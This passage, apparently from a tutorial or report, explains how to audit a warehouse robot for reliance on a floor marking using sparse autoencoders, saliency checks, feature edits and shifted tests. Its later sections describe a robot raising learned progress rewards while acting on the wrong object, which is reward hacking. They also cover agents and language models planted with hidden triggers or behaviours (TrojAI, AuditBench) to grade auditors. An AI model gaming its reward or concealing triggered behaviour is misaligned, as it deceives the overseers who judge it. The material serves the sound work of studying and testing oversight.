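The auditor next trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2,000 features and tests whether each one responds more strongly when the square is in view. At a 5% significance level, a feature unrelated to the square still passes one time in twenty. Suppose 20 features really follow the square, and each has an 80% chance of passing. The table shows how many features we should expect to still pass if the auditor repeats the test on new scenes.

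| Scenes in which the feature passed | Real square features | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| First and second sets | 12.8 | 5 | 72% |
| All three sets | 10.2 | 0.25 | 98% |

Retesting on held-out scenes removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also rejects more than a third of the real features that passed the first test. A stricter threshold has a similar drawback. Dividing 5% by 2,000 gives a threshold of 0.0025% per feature, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes weak features easy to miss.

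The calculation assumes that the sets of scenes are independent. If a window happens to be next to the square in one aisle, a window feature will pass in every frame from that aisle, however many there are. The auditor should therefore divide the scenes by aisle or building, not by frame. MIND's rule that a name must hold in new episodes serves the same purpose. The SAE shouldn't be trained on the held-out scenes either. Rogers and colleagues trained theirs on all 500 episodes they analysed, which is reasonable for describing those episodes but would weaken a claim about new ones.

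It is also worth comparing the trained SAE with a random one, because if both yield as many "square features", the auditor has learned little from the search. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation. On activations from real networks, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

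The audit must continue whether or not the search finds a square feature, because a sound robot may well detect floor markings, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the feature.

### Checking the heatmap

The auditor chooses a frame with the parcel on the left and an empty square on the right, and assigns each region of the image a share of the steering command. A large share for the square is a reason to test its effect on steering, but the auditor should first check that the attribution map depends on what the network learned.

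The standard check is to randomize the network's weights layer by layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image classifiers, and Huber and colleagues used it on maps of Atari agents. The 2018 paper also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training images, then compared their maps with maps from properly trained networks.

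Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

Integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun maps, gave a mixed result. Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers and could still see the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. The same could happen with hidden activations, because a strong activation can look important under a random gradient. The auditor should therefore keep the signs of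 the values and compare the maps numerically.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the images as well as the method. On images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Almost any map will highlight a single object on a plain background. For the warehouse robot, the auditor should run the check on frames where the parcel and the square are far apart.

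If a map fails the check, the audit continues without that method. Passing shows that the map is sensitive to the network's weights, but the map can still be wrong about the square.

### Changing the feature while the robot drives

If the robot follows the square, removing the square feature should let it reach a parcel elsewhere, and adding the feature at a patch of bare floor should draw the robot there. The auditor should write down both predictions in advance and repeat each edit with random directions of the same size.

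The robot also has to work when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, before any feature is changed. Jin and colleagues found that when this substitution made robots fail, the robots typically slowed almost to a halt and stayed there. A stationary robot keeps receiving the same image, so it keeps planning the same tiny movement. A robot that stalls after an edit may therefore have lost its ability to drive rather than its target, so the useful evidence is where the robot goes.

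If the reconstruction alone stops the robot, the auditor should abandon edits based on that SAE and go on to the shifted test. If the robot drives normally with the reconstruction in place but removing the feature changes nothing, the network may detect the square in another way, as the coverage of only 39% in the buzzsaw experiment suggests. If the robot goes where the auditor adds the feature, and adding random directions has no such effect, the policy can act on that feature. Even this result only narrows the possibilities, because a robot might use the square as a hint and still find parcels without it.

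### The shifted test and the value of a clean record

Suppose the auditor runs 40 trials in each of three kinds of scene.

| Scene | Parcels collected |
|---|---|
| Parcel on the square | 40 of 40 |
| Parcel on bare floor, no square in view | 39 of 40 |
| Parcel on bare floor, empty square in view | 22 of 40 |

The robot can find a parcel on bare floor, but it often fails to when there is an empty square. The last two rows differ by 42.5 percentage points, give or take about 16. This result completes the audit, and the robot fails it. The auditor should also record where the robot went in the 18 failed trials. If it steered around obstacles and stopped on the square, it behaved as if the square were its goal, but if it wandered, "spurious reliance" is the better description.

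If the robot had also collected only 22 parcels in the second row, it would still fail, but not because the square was drawing it away. It might have needed the square to find the parcel, or had trouble seeing parcels against bare floor.

A clean result needs more arithmetic. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

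(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. A single failure in those 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Repeated trials are not always independent. If the auditor runs 30 layouts ten times each, and the robot does the same thing every time on a given layout, the 300 trials give only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

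It also applies only to scenes like those in the test. Suppose the auditor had drawn 300 scenes from the same source as the training recordings, where the parcel is away from the square in 0.3% of scenes. The chance of drawing no such scene is 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41%. A robot that always drove to the square would therefore have about a 41% chance of passing every trial, though it would fail the first trial of the shifted test.

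To judge what the bound means in use, the auditor needs to know how often the cues will appear in different places. If the robot collects 2,000 parcels a day and 5% of them, or 100, stand away from an empty square, a 1% failure rate in those scenes means one failure a day. A robot that always followed the square would fail on all 100. The auditor and developer should agree on an acceptable rate before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that the robot has met.

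### What the auditor may write

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about the robot.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A feature follows the square in held-out scenes | "The network detects the square." |
| The square has a large share of the steering command, and the map passes the randomization check | "By this method, the square contributes to steering in these frames." |
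| Editing the feature redirects the robot, and control edits do not | "The policy can act on this feature in the scenes tested." |
| An empty square reduces success at collecting visible parcels | "The robot depends on the square in a way that causes failures." |
| The robot reaches the empty square from many starting points and around obstacles | "The robot behaves as if the square were its goal." |
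| 300 independent shifted trials without a failure | "In scenes like these, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence." |
| The search finds no square feature | "We found no square feature with these methods." |

The last row does not support the conclusion "the robot ignores the square", and no row supports the conclusion "the robot has the right goal". A clean result on a shifted test rules out only one suspected problem, so the report should list the coincidences that nobody tested.

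Auditors have little precedent for deciding how much weight to give features. Ahmed et al. and Jin et al. analysed robot policies for research, not to decide whether to deploy a particular robot.

### When the developer offers a repair

After a failed audit, the developer might propose using the features as a remedy. The robot could compare several movements and choose the one that most strengthens its "approaching the parcel" feature.

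*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this idea on *Octo* (2024), an open-source robot policy that builds its movements by gradually refining random numbers. In a simulator, SAE features reflected the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then generated several candidate movements at each step and picked the one with the highest SAE score. These movements scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

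| Way of choosing the movement | Successes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler, without SAE scores | 3 of 4 |
| Highest SAE score | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 of 4 |

Four starting conditions are too few to show that choosing by SAE score does harm. Assuming the runs are independent, a gap of 3 to 1 or wider in favour of the researchers' own sampler would occur by chance about 24% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Octo's normal procedure had also succeeded every time, which left no room for improvement. The result does show that a robot can raise its score on features associated with success without succeeding more often, so a developer who raises a feature score still has to show that the robot works better.

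A rising success rate can also hide a worsening fault. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot to open a drawer, using rewards from models that judge progress from images. Success rose, but so did the share of trials in which the robot failed by acting on the wrong object. Rewarding actual completion of the task raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. One starting policy succeeded in 23.0% of trials and failed on the wrong object in 16.6%. Training it with an image-based reward called Robometer led to 5.3 ± 2.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures than rewarding actual progress did.

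The warehouse developer should therefore repeat the whole shifted test after a repair, including the scenes with an empty square. The auditor should use new layouts, since the developer may have trained on the old ones.

### Grading auditors with planted faults

To measure how often the audit method gives the wrong answer, researchers need to test it on more than one robot. They can train a set of agents, plant a fault in some, and ask auditors who don't know which are which to judge each one. The auditors can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is passing a faulty agent, and a false alarm, which is failing a sound one. The sound agents should perform as well as the faulty ones in ordinary scenes, and someone outside the audit should hold the list of faults until the auditors have submitted their verdicts.

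The Atari agents with planted hints came close to this design, but each student compared two agents and couldn't answer that both were sound.

The researchers first have to confirm that the planted fault changes the agent's behavior. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent trained to normally play the Atari game Boxing well but play badly when a trigger appeared. Over 100 games, it averaged 52.22 points without the trigger and −62.69 with it.

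In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three false cues for image classifiers: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of eligible images to the class linked to it, and as sound if every cue switched fewer than 10%.

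Saliency maps from faulty networks could locate the tag when the researchers knew to include it in the image, but maps from fault-free networks also highlighted it. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag, maps from faulty networks scored 0.47 to 0.88 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and maps from fault-free networks scored 0.41 to 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, and when the images contained no tag or stripes, the maps gave little sign of a fault.

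The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
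| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median rating for faulty networks to the midpoint, which was not low enough to reject them. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected them. This supports listing the coincidences before making any maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown false cues.

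More recent studies of image networks mostly test cues that the researchers already know. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the false cue in each of seven classes of photograph, such as graffiti on freight cars, but earlier work had reported those classes as faulty and the researchers chose images that contained the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) usefully varied a fault's strength by changing the share of dog training images that carried a coloured patch, with 17 values from 0% to 100%.

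The largest blind tests of game-playing and driving agents come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden malicious behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of these tests. In one, a wheeled agent normally drove to a target, but drove at an obstacle when other moving objects took up certain positions around it. Competing teams submitted programs that judged whether each agent had a planted trigger. The programs that met the organisers' accuracy threshold averaged an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the round.

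These results are impressive, but they don't show that auditors can find an accidental fault in a robot with a camera. The agents received small symbolic grids or distance readings instead of images. The organisers planted the triggers and gave the teams labelled examples to practise on. The averages also leave out the programs that did badly.

Reese and colleagues recognised that teams could learn from their scores, because each team could submit a new program about every 12 hours. The organisers therefore kept a second hidden set of agents to check whether the programs had adapted to the first. They also tested language models with weaker faults. Four programs that had perfect scores on strong triggers did much worse on 12 models with weaker ones, and in the worst case did no better than guessing.

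A grading test should also compare auditors who can look inside the network with auditors who can't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 language models that had hidden behaviours, using an AI system as the auditor. The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Some tools revealed relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use, so a good score for a tool on its own doesn't guarantee a better audit. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor could make ten guesses, the test measured misses but not false alarms.

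Both error rates matter when someone has to act on a verdict. Suppose an auditor fails 17 of 20 faulty robots and 4 of 20 sound ones, and one robot in 20 is faulty in practice. Among 1,000 robots, the auditor would fail about 42 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 18% of the robots it failed would be faulty. A shifted test aimed at the suspected cue could then clear many of the sound robots it failed.

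Twenty faulty robots are also too few to establish a low miss rate. Even if the auditor had caught all 20, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 14%. To bring that bound below 5%, the auditor would have to catch about 60 in a row.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise from ordinary training. Brown and Young's maze agents could help with this problem, because the researchers trained them in more than 100 different ways and measured what each one pursues. Auditors could receive some of these agents without the measurements and try to predict the results.
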